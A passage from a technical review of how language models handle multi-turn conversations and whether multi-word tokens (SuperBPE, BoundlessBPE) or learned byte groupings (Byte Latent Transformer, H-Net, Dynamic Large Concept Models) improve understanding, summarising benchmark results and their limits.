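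Fifteen models received each instruction ten times in each of three forms: the original text, a list of all its pieces in one turn, and one piece per turn. Another language model played the user. On average, the models kept 95.1% of their original score with the list, but the score fell by 39% with one piece per turn. On the summarisation task, GPT-4o scored 23.9 out of 100 with either the original text or the list, and 10.6 with one piece per turn.

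In Laban and colleagues' experiment, the list and the conversation contain the same facts in similar words, so the tokeniser splits them in much the same way. Token size alone therefore can't explain why the models did well with the list and badly with the conversation. The experiment did not vary the tokeniser, so it can't rule out that a model with larger units would do better with conversations.

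Most of the loss came from inconsistency. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Spreading the request over several turns lowered the scores of good runs by 16% and more than doubled the gap between good and bad runs. The models could thus often put the pieces together, but not reliably.

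Laban and colleagues name four likely causes:

- The models offer a full answer too early and guess the missing details.
- They then lean on their own wrong answers.
- They give too much weight to the first and last turns and neglect the middle.
- They write long replies, which bring in more assumptions.

Repeating the facts recovered only part of the lost performance. Across four tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the request came in pieces, 76.6 when the user restated everything in a final turn, and 93.0 with the original text.

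Newer models still lose accuracy in this setting. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put the pieces in a more natural order and dropped the two tasks without a single right answer. Average scores still fell from about 91 to 48.5 for GPT-5.2 and from 94.7 to 60.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking.

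The losses were smaller in a different kind of test, which had one request and two follow-ups. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on the first request and 68.6% on the second follow-up. That drop may come from the grading rather than the dialogue, because the model that judged the answers did not see the evidence gathered for earlier requests.

None of these studies changed the tokeniser, so they don't isolate the effect of the units. SuperBPE, which allows tokens to span several words, is one of the few changes to the tokeniser that have been tested on dialogue, in this case on conversational questions. The studies of multi-turn failure examine other causes. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that models rely too much on their own mistaken turns, and that omitting all of a model's earlier replies sometimes does no harm.

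Liu and colleagues attribute failures in dialogue to unclear requests. Their models had the facts but misinterpreted what the user wanted done with them, for example by taking a new detail as approval of the last answer. A memory system that retrieves facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. When a second copy of a model rewrote the conversation as one complete request, the score rose to 73.9, also without any change to the tokeniser.

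They also argue that larger models and better training alone cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information the model needs. That claim is too strong for their own test, because the user has stated every necessary fact by the last turn. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) closed most of the gap with further training.

Chen and colleagues first trained each model to wait or ask when facts were missing, and to answer once it had them all. In the second stage, the model wrote its own replies throughout a conversation. The researchers then trained its next-token probabilities for the final answer to be closer to those the original model gave when it read the same facts as a list.

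The training was tested on five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using school maths problems. In conversations, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, compared with 71.5% for the original model with the list. Phi-4's accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%, compared with 89.4% for the original with the list. Across the five models, the training recovered 75% to 100% of the accuracy lost in conversations.

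This is the best evidence that subword tokens were not the main obstacle in these tasks, because most of the loss disappeared even though the models kept their vocabularies. The evidence is limited, however, because the test had about 100 problems, the simulated user was cooperative and did not change goals, and the smallest model became 7.6 points worse at answering from the list.

Real users do change their minds, and models' trouble with this is closer to a problem with dialogue understanding itself. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) covers eight models and four kinds of task. When one side of the conversation proposed a change to the task, accuracy fell by 5.6 points if the other side accepted it and by 8.1 points if the other side rejected it. To answer correctly, a model has to recognise whether the change was accepted and work out which version of the task applies.

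Accuracy also fell, by 5.7 and 7.5 points, when the proposal and the decision were in a single turn, so much of the difficulty comes from the decision, not the number of turns. The models did about equally well on the old and new versions when the request stated either one directly. Extra discussion that changed nothing lowered accuracy by another 4.4 points. GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4 were still at least 85% accurate on code in every multi-turn condition, but losses were larger in databases, maths and tasks that call other programs.

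## Do tokens that span several words help?

Ordinary BPE merges stop at spaces, so an expression such as "fell through", in the exchange about Jane, takes at least two tokens. A superword token, which covers more than one word, could represent the whole expression. In *SuperBPE*, Liu, Hayase and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with superword tokens against a model with an ordinary BPE vocabulary of the same size. These models have 8 billion parameters, three times as many as the largest models that Lotz and colleagues trained to compare tokenisers.

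### Subwords first, then phrases

SuperBPE builds its vocabulary in two stages.

1. Ordinary BPE runs with its usual rule that no merge may cross a space. It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, the transition point t.
2. The program drops the rule and carries on merging from the same vocabulary until it reaches the final size T. The most frequent pair may now be two whole words, such as "of" and "the".

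If t equals T, there is no second stage and the result is ordinary BPE. If t is zero, the space rule never applies, and the resulting tokeniser compresses text less well than SuperBPE because BPE never undoes a poor early merge.

Suppose a text contains "in the" 50 times and "on the" 40 times, and " the" (with its space) is already one piece. The pair "n" + " the" occurs 90 times, "i" + "n" 50 times and "o" + "n" 40 times. Without the rule against merging across word boundaries, BPE makes "n the" first, and then cuts the "n" off "when" in "when the". With the rule, BPE builds "in" and "on" first, and the second stage can then join them to " the".

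Liu and colleagues found that tokens built without the rule often consist of the end of one word and the start of the next. Such tokens seem to harm models. In *Boundless Byte Pair Encoding*, Schmidt, Reddy and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier comparison of 18 tokenisers in which the one without pretokenisation gave the worst results.

Liu and colleagues illustrate SuperBPE with the 40-byte sentence "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." BPE cuts it into 13 tokens, one for each word and punctuation mark, or 3.1 bytes per token. SuperBPE cuts it into 7, or 5.7 bytes per token.

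A token in ordinary BPE cannot be longer than a word. The average word in Liu and colleagues' test text was 4.68 bytes long, so even a vocabulary containing every word in the language could not average more than that per token. BPE with 200,000 entries already reached 4.45, so a larger vocabulary could add little. SuperBPE passed 4.68 with only about 12,000 entries. With 200,000 entries and a transition point of 80,000, it reached 6.63 bytes per token, so it needed a third fewer tokens than BPE for the same text.

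### A comparison at equal computation

The models used the design and training text of OLMo 2, an open language model, and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens. Each read about 18,000 bytes of text at a time. That took 4,096 tokens for the BPE model but 3,000 for the SuperBPE model with a transition point of 180,000, so each training step took less computation with SuperBPE. Liu and colleagues trained the SuperBPE models for more steps so that all the models used the same total computation. They also trained a SuperBPE model with 11.3 billion parameters, which needs as much computation per byte to run as the BPE model.

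| Model | Bytes per token | Training steps | Billions of operations per byte when running | Average score on 30 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPE, 8 billion parameters | 4.46 | 76,543 | 3.75 | 39.8 |
| SuperBPE, 8 billion, t = 80,000 | 6.63 | 118,419 | 2.42 | 42.9 |
| SuperBPE, 8 billion, t = 160,000 | 6.33 | 112,722 | 2.54 | 43.4 |
| SuperBPE, 8 billion, t = 180,000 | 6.09 | 107,982 | 2.65 | 43.8 |
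| SuperBPE, 11 billion, t = 180,000 | 6.09 | 77,525 | 3.75 | 43.8 |

The best 8-billion-parameter model with superword tokens beat the BPE model by 4.0 points on average and on 25 of the 30 tasks. It uses 27% fewer tokens for the same text, and Liu and colleagues report that it also saves 27% of the computation. The saving works out to 29% from their count of operations per byte, because the computation in attention falls faster than the number of tokens.

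This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the units. Every step covered about the same amount of text, so the SuperBPE model with t = 180,000 trained on 41% more text than the BPE model. Schaeffer and Koyejo warn that such designs, which separate computation from the amount of text a model has seen, make tokeniser experiments hard to compare. The 11-billion model avoids this problem because it used the same computation as the BPE model and saw almost the same amount of text. It also averaged 43.8, but it has 39% more parameters. A developer with a fixed budget gains either way, because shorter sequences free up the computation for the extra text or parameters. The gain is weaker evidence that a model understands a phrase better when the phrase is one token.

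The model with the longest tokens (t = 80,000) had the most phrases in its vocabulary and was trained on the most text, but it scored 0.9 points below the model with t = 180,000. Liu and colleagues trained one model in each setting, so a gap of that size could be due to chance.

### Most of the gain is on multiple choice

Twelve of the 30 tasks are multiple choice, and on these the SuperBPE model with t = 180,000 gained 9.7 points on average. On the other 18, where the model has to write an answer, a program or a string of characters, it gained about 0.3 points.

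| Task | Answer | BPE | SuperBPE, 8 billion | SuperBPE, 11 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | Multiple choice | 46.6 | 67.1 | 60.6 |
| OpenbookQA (science and common sense) | Multiple choice | 33.2 | 54.4 | 46.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | Multiple choice | 36.5 | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Free | 60.6 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | Free | 75.1 | 75.8 | 77.2 |
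| CoQA (conversation about a passage) | Free | 12.6 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a story) | Free | 77.0 | 70.6 | 75.8 |

The models seem to have learned about the same amount, since they scored almost the same when they had to write out answers to trivia questions. The BPE model was weak at multiple-choice questions, scoring 33.2% on OpenbookQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. It may have learned many of the answers without being able to match them to the right letter. Superword tokens could have helped with this matching, but it is unclear why, because an option letter is a single token under either tokeniser.

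The 30 tasks include no summarisation, and only one, CoQA, is conversational. It asks a series of questions about a passage, some of which, such as "What colour was it?", make sense only in light of the earlier ones. The gain of 0.6 points on CoQA is too small to count as an improvement, and all the models scored below 14%, so the task was unlikely to reveal a difference.

LAMBADA asks a model to predict the last word of a story, which a reader can work out only from the whole passage. It is the clearest test of using wide context among the 30 tasks, and the only one on which the SuperBPE model did worse than the BPE model by a statistically significant margin. The SuperBPE model was ahead for most of its training, but its score fell from 75.8% to 70.6% at the end. All four SuperBPE models finished below the BPE model.

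One possible cause is that longer tokens can distort predictions at the end of a prompt. If "by the way" is a single token, a model rarely sees "by the" followed by a separate "way" in training. When a prompt ends with "by the", the model may therefore give the obvious next word, "way", too low a probability. Ordinary English BPE avoids most such cases because its tokens cannot span several words, but SuperBPE allows tokens that do.

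Liu and colleagues knew of the problem and barred any token containing a colon followed by a space, because many test prompts end in a colon. They did not test whether the same problem explains the LAMBADA result. The problem does not arise between turns in chat models, because special tokens separate the user's words from the reply.

### Why bits per byte stayed level

The two kinds of model predicted text almost equally well. After training, the BPE model had an error of 0.7465 bits per byte, the SuperBPE model of the same size 0.7482, and the 11-billion-parameter model 0.7445. Training had therefore removed the advantage that Schaeffer and Koyejo showed SuperBPE's vocabulary has in untrained models.

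Joining words into one token doesn't reduce the information the model has to predict. Suppose a BPE model gives "by" a probability of 1/64, then "the" 1/4 and "way" 1/2. The losses are 6, 2 and 1 bits, 9 in total. A SuperBPE model that is equally good at predicting the phrase gives the single token "by the way" a probability of 1/512. The loss is again 9 bits, so the loss per byte is the same.

The errors were distributed differently, however. The BPE model made many very easy predictions, such as "the", "of" and "to", which appear as separate tokens about ten times as often under BPE as under SuperBPE. When Liu and colleagues left out these three tokens, SuperBPE did better by 0.02 bits per byte. It also made fewer very bad predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that having fewer very bad predictions explains SuperBPE's better task scores, because tests tend to score the words that are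 hardest to predict. If so, the written answers should have improved more than they did.

Schaeffer and Koyejo offer another reason why error and accuracy can part ways. On a multiple-choice question, the number of bits that a model needs for the correct answer has three parts:

bits for the answer = bits for giving one of the options at all + bits for choosing the right option + bits for its exact wording

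Accuracy depends only on the middle part. Across 49 trained models with different tokenisers, the choice of tokeniser mainly affected the first part. How close two models are in bits per byte therefore does not determine whether they choose the same answers.

### Frequent sequences and units of meaning

Liu and colleagues observe that SuperBPE tokens often capture expressions that work as a single unit, such as "by the way", "by accident" and "in the long run". Memorising these makes sense because their meaning is not simply the sum of their words. But the second stage chooses pairs by frequency, like ordinary BPE, so it doesn't distinguish idioms from words that often appear together.

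In their list of the twelve most common word patterns among the new tokens, the largest group, with 906 tokens, is a noun plus a preposition, such as "case of" and "hint of". Another 566 tokens pair a verb with a word like "the" or "a", such as "discovered the" and "issued a". In "the team discovered the cause", "the" belongs with "cause", so a token for "discovered the" crosses a phrase boundary. Of the 3,695 tokens in the twelve patterns, 62% end in a preposition or a word like "the". These tokens save space, but they match units of meaning no better than single words do.

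Expressions whose words can be separated are also hard to cover with multi-word tokens. The vocabulary could include "fell through", but covering "pick her up" and its variants would require a token for every possible object.

Choosing tokens by frequency can also produce tokens from text that isn't a phrase. One document in the training text repeated a single academic paper 2,224 times, which produced the token "chunk-based processing". Other long tokens came from the Project Gutenberg licence and from a line on websites that begins "You are commenting using your". To prevent this, Liu and colleagues limited tokens to four words. Without such a limit, the same problem can occur in Chinese even with ordinary BPE, which can join whole phrases because written Chinese has no spaces. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes Chinese tokens taken from pornographic websites.

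Di Nicco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Adaptive Frequency Threshold Byte Pair Encoding*, criticise SuperBPE for favouring short, frequent pairs over longer phrases. Their method, AdaBPE, admits a candidate when its share of the tokens in the text reaches a threshold that falls with its length:

threshold = 0.0001 × 0.3ⁿ, where n is the number of words

AdaBPE keeps a two-word phrase whole only if it occurs at least 9 times per million tokens. The threshold is 2.7 times for a three-word phrase and 0.8 for a four-word phrase. AdaBPE keeps "late at night" and "at the end of" whole, which SuperBPE splits, but it needed slightly more tokens than SuperBPE on two of three collections of ordinary English. Because it still selects phrases by frequency, it cannot distinguish "late at night", which is a complete phrase, from "at the end of", which stops in the middle of one.

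Di Nicco and colleagues trained small models to test whether the better phrases helped. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, the AdaBPE model scored 19.7% and the SuperBPE model 19.5%. Guessing would give 20%, so this result doesn't show which tokens are better.

### BoundlessBPE and faster training

Schmidt and colleagues developed a similar method, BoundlessBPE, at the same time as SuperBPE but for a different reason. They found that ordinary BPE turns well over 90% of the words in a text into single tokens, which leaves few choices about how to divide the text. In BoundlessBPE, two neighbouring words may merge as soon as each is a single token. Each step makes the most frequent merge, whether inside a word or between words, so the method needs no transition point. It splits "To be or not to be" into "To be", " or not" and " to be".

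With a vocabulary of about 131,000 entries, 31.3% of the merges joined words, and tokens covered at least 19.7% more bytes on average than with ordinary methods. The method aimed to spread token frequencies more evenly. Tokens such as "the car" and "the house" take over some of the occurrences of "the", which is extremely common and carries little information. Schmidt and colleagues say their superwords are "not necessarily semantically cohesive", and they evaluated them by compression and token frequencies rather than by training language models.

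In Liu and colleagues' analysis, 57% of the BPE vocabulary was enough to write 99% of the text, and the rest was a long tail of rare entries. For SuperBPE with t = 180,000, the figure was 70%. SuperBPE's more even spread leaves fewer rare entries, which should mean fewer glitch tokens, though Liu and colleagues did not test for these.

Building such a vocabulary used to be slow. BoundlessBPE needed 4.7 days of processor time for one gigabyte of text, compared with 59 seconds for ordinary BPE. Ordinary BPE can work from a list of distinct words, but merges across words depend on which words appear next to each other, so early superword programs kept whole documents in memory and searched through them.

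Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter (2026), in *Faster Superword Tokenization*, cut training time to 603 seconds for BoundlessBPE and 593 for SuperBPE, a speedup of more than 600 times. Their program first applies ordinary BPE. It then finds sequences of neighbouring words that are each a single token, because only these can merge, and stores each distinct sequence once with its count. In "Tokenization of the multilingual", the first and last words take two tokens each, which leaves the sequence "of the". Rewriting the program in a faster programming language contributed only a factor of about 3.4 to this speedup.

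Developers build a tokeniser only once, so this does not make the language model faster, but it does make learning phrases from much larger collections of text practical. Schmidt and colleagues say that the task results for SuperBPE carry over to their version, which is likely but untested. Their version merges only whole words in the second stage, whereas the original can merge any neighbouring pieces.

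### Later tests and adoption

Later work has confirmed the saving in tokens. Di Nicco and colleagues found that SuperBPE used between 13% and 25% fewer tokens than BPE on five datasets, with the smallest savings on mathematical notation. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) reports that SuperBPE averaged about 6.16 bytes per token on English, against 4.57 for Llama 3's tokeniser, which has a smaller vocabulary.

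Some languages need many more tokens than others, and longer tokens can also even out these differences. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) reports tests with up to 2,940 SuperBPE tokenisers. For ten languages chosen at random, picking the right SuperBPE vocabulary size for each made their token counts almost equal, but no choice of sizes could do this with BPE.

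There is less support for the idea that fewer tokens lead to better answers. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained models of 1.27 billion parameters with 46 tokenisers, including SuperBPE, and kept everything else the same. In the main comparison of 29 tokenisers, models whose tokenisers compressed text more tended to have lower bits per byte in their training languages (rank correlation −0.51). Compression did not significantly predict how well models judged grammar or wrote short Python programs. These results pool several kinds of tokeniser, so they neither confirm nor refute the 4.0-point gain that Liu and colleagues measured. None of the tests involved summaries or conversations.

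The large language models Jurassic (2021) and BloombergGPT (2023) used Unigram tokenisers that allowed tokens to cross spaces. But Schmidt and colleagues wrote in 2026 that virtually all current large language models use BPE, and they named slow training as a barrier to adopting superwords. BPE's design may be another obstacle. Land points out that its ordered list of merges makes changes of this kind complicated to implement, while developers can directly edit a Unigram vocabulary because it is a list of scored pieces.

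## Can a model learn where its own units begin and end?

SuperBPE chooses its phrases once, by frequency, and uses that list to split every later text. Some newer models group bytes or tokens into longer pieces as they read, without a fixed list, so the same words can form one piece in one text and several in another. The model computes the numbers that represent each piece from the piece's contents, so a piece can be any length.

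These designs could save computation, because a large model does not have to run for every easily predicted letter. They could also produce units that match words, phrases or ideas. The evidence for the saving in computation is much stronger.

### Starting a new piece where the next byte is uncertain

Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, describe a model from Meta that groups bytes into "patches". It works in five steps.

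1. A small model with 100 million parameters reads the text byte by byte and estimates the probability of every possible next byte.
2. A program turns these probabilities into an entropy, which measures how uncertain the small model is. A new patch starts at any byte whose entropy is above a threshold.
3. A light encoder combines the bytes of each patch into one list of numbers.
4. A large model processes the patches in order, running once per patch. In the biggest version it has 6.4 billion parameters.
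5. A small decoder uses the large model's output to write the next patch, one byte at a time.

If p(v) is the probability of the byte v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

where the sum covers all 256 possible bytes. If sixteen bytes are equally likely, the entropy is 4 bits. If one byte has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, it is about 0.47 bits.

Pagnoni and colleagues show the patches for a sentence that describes *Game of Thrones* as "a fantasy epic by George R.R. Martin". Many authors could follow "by", so the entropy is high and "G" starts a patch. The entropy is still high at the next byte, so "e" starts another. After "Ge", the small model can predict the rest with high probability, and the patch runs to the end of the name. This splits the name into "G", which is one byte, and "eorge R.R. Martin", which is 17. The second patch isn't a name or a phrase, because its starting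 point depends on how hard the next byte was to predict.

Repetition also changes where patches begin and end. In a multiple-choice physics question, the phrase "with an rms deviation of about" was split into many patches the first time it appeared, but fell inside very large patches the next three times. Pagnoni and colleagues thought this might harm reasoning. For their largest training run, they reset the small model's context at each new line and started a new patch wherever entropy rose sharply from one byte to the next.

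They compared this 8-billion-parameter model with a Llama 3-style model that used ordinary BPE tokens and the same amount of training computation. A third model started a new patch after each space or similar character. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Task | BPE tokens | Patches at spaces | Patches by entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
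| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 58.1 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| HumanEval (writing programs) | 31.1 | 27.4 | 35.4 |
| Average of seven tasks | 60.0 | 58.0 | 61.1 |
| Average length of a unit in bytes | 4.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The entropy patches were about as long as tokens, so larger units cannot explain the gain of 1.1 points. Pagnoni and colleagues also lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 for the tests, which raised the scores but made the large model run more often. The comparison therefore matches the models on training computation but not on the computation used to answer.

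A separate experiment tested longer patches, which, like SuperBPE's longer units, freed computation for a larger model. With patches of eight bytes, a model with 6.6 billion parameters needs the same computation per byte as a BPE model with 3.6 billion. The patch models predicted text worse than the BPE models after short training, but better after training on about a trillion bytes, 2.5 times the amount that is most efficient for the BPE model.

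Reading bytes made the model much better at handling damaged text. Pagnoni and colleagues altered the HellaSwag questions in five ways, such as dropping letters, repeating them or capitalising them at random. The entropy-patch model averaged 64.3% on these, against 56.9% for the BPE model, and equalled a Llama 3.1 model trained on 16 times as much text. On tests about letters and words, it scored 54.1% against the BPE model's 27.5%. It spelled words correctly 99.9% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the BPE model, but was worse at deleting a word from a sentence, at 56.1% against 75.5%.

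In translation from 27 languages into English, the entropy-patch model's average BLEU score was 14.0, compared with 12.1 for the BPE model. Results were mixed for languages written without spaces between words. The entropy-patch model scored higher than the BPE model from Khmer into English (9.5 versus 4.4), about the same from Thai into English, and lower from English into Thai (7.7 versus 10.5).

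### Training the boundaries along with the model

The small model that places the boundaries in the Byte Latent Transformer is trained only to predict bytes, so it gets no feedback on whether a boundary helped the large model. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) introduces H-Net, which learns the boundaries and the rest of the model in a single training process.

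An encoder first computes a hidden state for each byte. From these, H-Net derives one list of numbers for the current byte (q) and another for the byte before it (k), and compares their directions:

p = ½ · (1 − cos(q, k))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, so p runs from 0 to 1. A new chunk starts wherever p is at least 0.5. Only the hidden states at these starting points go to the large main network, so the encoder has to learn to put the necessary information in them. A decoder then combines the main network's latest output with the byte-level details to predict the next byte.

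Training such a model is hard because a cut is a yes-or-no decision. The usual method works out how a tiny change to each parameter would affect the error, but a tiny change usually leaves every cut in place. Hwang and colleagues make the effect gradual by blending neighbouring chunks:

blended output = P · (output for this chunk) + (1 − P) · (blended output for the previous chunk)

P is the value of p at the start of the chunk. At P = 1 the chunk keeps its own output, and at P = 0.5 half of the result comes from the text before it. Training can then measure whether a more confident boundary would lower the error. When Hwang and colleagues removed the blending, chunk lengths swung widely during training and prediction became much worse.

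The training also needs a target for length, since otherwise the model might make almost every byte its own chunk or discard too much. Hwang and colleagues add a penalty:

penalty = N/(N − 1) · [(N − 1) · F · G + (1 − F) · (1 − G)]

F is the share of bytes that start a chunk, G is the average of p, and N is the intended chunk length. With N = 6, the penalty is 1 when F and G are both one sixth, and 1.8 when both are one half. The researchers roughly set the chunk length by choosing N, and the model learns where to cut.

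H-Net can also stack levels, with the main network itself an H-Net that groups the first chunks into longer ones. In the two-level version, each level has a target of keeping one position in three. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026), a follow-up, explains that the ratios multiply, so the final chunks should average about nine bytes. In Hwang and colleagues' English models, they averaged about seven.

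### What the learned boundaries added

Hwang and colleagues trained all their main models on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, with nearly equal computation per byte. The baselines were BPE models with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters and the tokeniser of GPT-2. Another version of H-Net kept the network but cut at spaces and similar characters by a fixed rule. These are the results at the larger size:

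| Model | Parameters | Bits per byte | Average score on seven tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE tokens | 1.3 billion | 0.730 | 55.5 |
| H-Net, cuts at spaces | 1.6 billion | 0.726 | 57.1 |
| H-Net, one learned level | 1.3 billion | 0.728 | 56.2 |
| H-Net, two learned levels | 1.6 billion | 0.715 | 58.2 |

One level of learned boundaries did no better than the rule about spaces. At the smaller size, they had the same bits per byte and nearly the same average score. Two learned levels did best at both sizes, beating the BPE model by 2.2 and 2.7 points. But Hwang and colleagues didn't test a second level on top of the space rule, so the gain may come from having two levels rather than from learning both sets of boundaries.

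The two-level model was much better than the BPE model on noisy text. It averaged 40.9% on damaged HellaSwag questions, compared with 32.3% for the BPE model and the 25% expected from guessing. Most of that lead came from text in all capitals or randomly mixed upper and lower case, and neither model did well on text with a space between every letter.

Learned boundaries should help most in text without spaces. For Chinese, Hwang and colleagues trained new models and gave the BPE baseline Llama 3's tokeniser, which suits the language better than GPT-2's. On a test of what pronouns refer to, the BPE model scored 59.9%, the space rule 62.9% and two learned levels 66.3%. The learned version also had the lowest bits per byte, 0.703 against 0.740 for BPE. On program code, which is full of spaces and punctuation, the space rule and the learned boundaries predicted almost equally well, and both beat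 BPE. This fits the idea that learned boundaries mainly serve to find words that the text doesn't mark.

The sample texts support this reading. With one level, H-Net cuts mostly at spaces, so its chunks are close to words. With two levels, the first cuts at spaces and after the opening letters of words, and the second produces words and short groups such as "the backbone", "such as" and "(ii)". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces from a passage, the one-level model often still cut between words. These chunks are about the size of SuperBPE's superword tokens, which average up to 6.6 bytes.

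### Boundaries and difficulty

A model that places a boundary at a space may not be treating the word as a unit. *SOMBRERO* (2026), a study of boundary placement, explains that starting a chunk on a space gives the model extra computation for predicting the first letter of the next word. That letter is usually the hardest to predict, and the rest of the word is easier. Difficulty alone could therefore produce boundaries that look like word boundaries. *SOMBRERO* uses the error on the first byte of each chunk to measure how well the boundaries match the difficult bytes.

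Some bytes are much harder to predict than others. Wang and colleagues found that, compared with subword models, their own byte model and H-Net had more bytes with almost no error and more with very large errors. For H-Net they left out tabs, line breaks and curly brackets, which were unusually hard for it because of how its training text was filtered. It therefore makes sense to use more computation on some parts of the text than on others, whether or not the resulting pieces mean anything.

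In school maths problems, a model's cuts can closely follow difficulty. *When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) checked where the public H-Net models start chunks in 1,292 written solutions with 3,547 intermediate results. One level of the two-level model started a chunk at the equals sign before 99.9% of these results. The one-level model started a chunk at the first digit of 23.9% of them, and it predicted 36.6% of those results correctly, compared with 51.2% of the others. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if the model cuts where it is unsure.

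The same study found that entropy patching doesn't start patches at computed values when the model is allowed only a few patches. This is probably because a digit is almost certain to follow an equals sign, and a choice among ten digits has an entropy of at most 3.3 bits. The first letter of a new word can be more uncertain than that, so a patch may start there even though the number matters more to the answer. A summariser could have the same problem with a date or a dose.

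### Grouping tokens into "concepts"

Byte models use part of their capacity to form words. In *Dynamic Large Concept Models*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from ordinary tokens instead, so that the learned pieces, which they call concepts, can be phrases or longer units. Ten layers process the tokens, a boundary rule groups them, sixteen wider layers process the concepts, and six layers use the result to predict single tokens.

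The model has 2.3 billion parameters and averages about four tokens per concept. Its baseline has 1.3 billion parameters and no concepts, and both trained on a trillion tokens of English and Chinese web text, code and mathematics. Qu and colleagues describe the two models as needing comparable computation to run, because the new model's wide middle layers process only a quarter as many positions. The conference abstract of *Dynamic Large Concept Models* reports about 34% less computation for the new model.

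Qu and colleagues report that the average score over twelve tasks rose 2.69 points, from 41.23% to 43.92%. But the new model's twelve scores in their results average 42.24%, a gain of only 1.0 point. The largest gain was on OpenbookQA, where the baseline scored 23.8% and the new model 26.8%, and guessing would give 25%. Both models were also near the level of guessing on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, so differences on these tasks are weak evidence about reasoning.

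Scores fell on both of the tasks that Qu and colleagues class as text understanding. They dropped from 64.0% to 62.5% on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, and from 36.0% to 35.3% on RACE, a set of reading-comprehension exams. Qu and colleagues suggest that grouping tokens blurs small distinctions within a concept, such as a negation. The drops are small and could be due to chance, but larger units did not help on the tasks closest to what a summariser has to do.

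In their training, a model that set the size of its own units with a learned boundary predictor first grouped texts of 8,192 tokens into about 2,000 concepts. The number then gradually rose to about 4,300, or 1.9 tokens per concept, despite a penalty meant to keep the ratio at four. Grouping tokens loses information, so the pressure to predict the next token accurately outweighed the penalty. With a fixed rule that cuts where neighbouring hidden states differ by more than a threshold, the ratio stayed at four.

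Qu and colleagues also fixed the learned predictor by applying the penalty to the average over many texts, so that one text could have longer concepts than another. The average concept length then settled at 3.9 tokens, and the model did better on five of six tasks, by 0.7 points on average. But next-token prediction by itself pushed the model towards smaller units, the opposite of what the mismatch claim would suggest.

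### How far the pieces reach

The exchange about Jane gives a rough sense of scale. It has 114 bytes and 28 tokens. If each model's average length held for this text, it would divide as follows:

| Unit | Average length in bytes | Number in the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Byte Latent Transformer, 8-billion model | 4.5 | 25 |
| H-Net, two levels | 7 | 16 |
| Byte Latent Transformer, longest patches | 8 | 14 |
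| Dynamic Large Concept Models, 4 tokens | 16 | 7 |
| Elementary discourse unit | 23 | 5 |
| Dynamic Large Concept Models, 8 tokens | 33 | 3 to 4 |
| Sentence | 38 | 3 |

Only the concepts made of tokens are as long as clauses. Qu and colleagues show a casual passage about making coffee, divided into concepts with a target length of eight tokens. One of the eleven pieces is a complete clause, "Then I went down the French press rabbit hole". Another, "'ve been trying to perfect my morning coffee routine lately", ends where its sentence ends, but the subject is in the previous piece. Others stop in the middle of a phrase, such as "was fine, but a". In program code, some pieces are whole lines, and in a mathematical passage one is a complete noun phrase of twelve words.

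These pieces are about as long as discourse units, but their boundaries mostly fall in different places. Qu and colleagues give samples but don't count how often the boundaries match those of clauses. They chose four tokens for their main model, partly because they thought four matched intuitive divisions of meaning better than eight. At four, the coffee passage has pieces such as "I started", "with" and "to perfect".

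Hwang and colleagues suggest that adding levels could lead from words to clauses and sentences, but they stopped at two levels. A third level that kept one position in three might reach about 20 bytes per chunk, close to the length of a clause. But nothing in the training would make its boundaries fall between clauses.

None of the three models was tested on summarisation or dialogue. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions, with some programming and translation for the Byte Latent Transformer. The nearest thing to a test of wide context was LAMBADA, the story task on which SuperBPE did worse than BPE. At the larger size, H-Net with two learned levels scored 50.5% on it, against 48.1% for BPE. A simpler network that cut at spaces and had no second level scored highest, at 51.3%. This is weak evidence that the models follow a story better, and no evidence that learned boundaries are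 the reason.

### Size, speed and later work

Most of these results come from models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest H-Net used as much computation as a BPE model with 1.3 billion parameters, and Hwang and colleagues say larger models may have stability problems. The Dynamic Pooling Transformer of 2023, an earlier model with learned boundaries, was too unstable in training to grow large or to stack levels. The Byte Latent Transformer reached 8 billion parameters, but it sets boundaries using a fixed threshold and a separately trained small model. Hwang and colleagues point out that it also uses a lookup table for short runs of bytes, which adds about 3 billion parameters.

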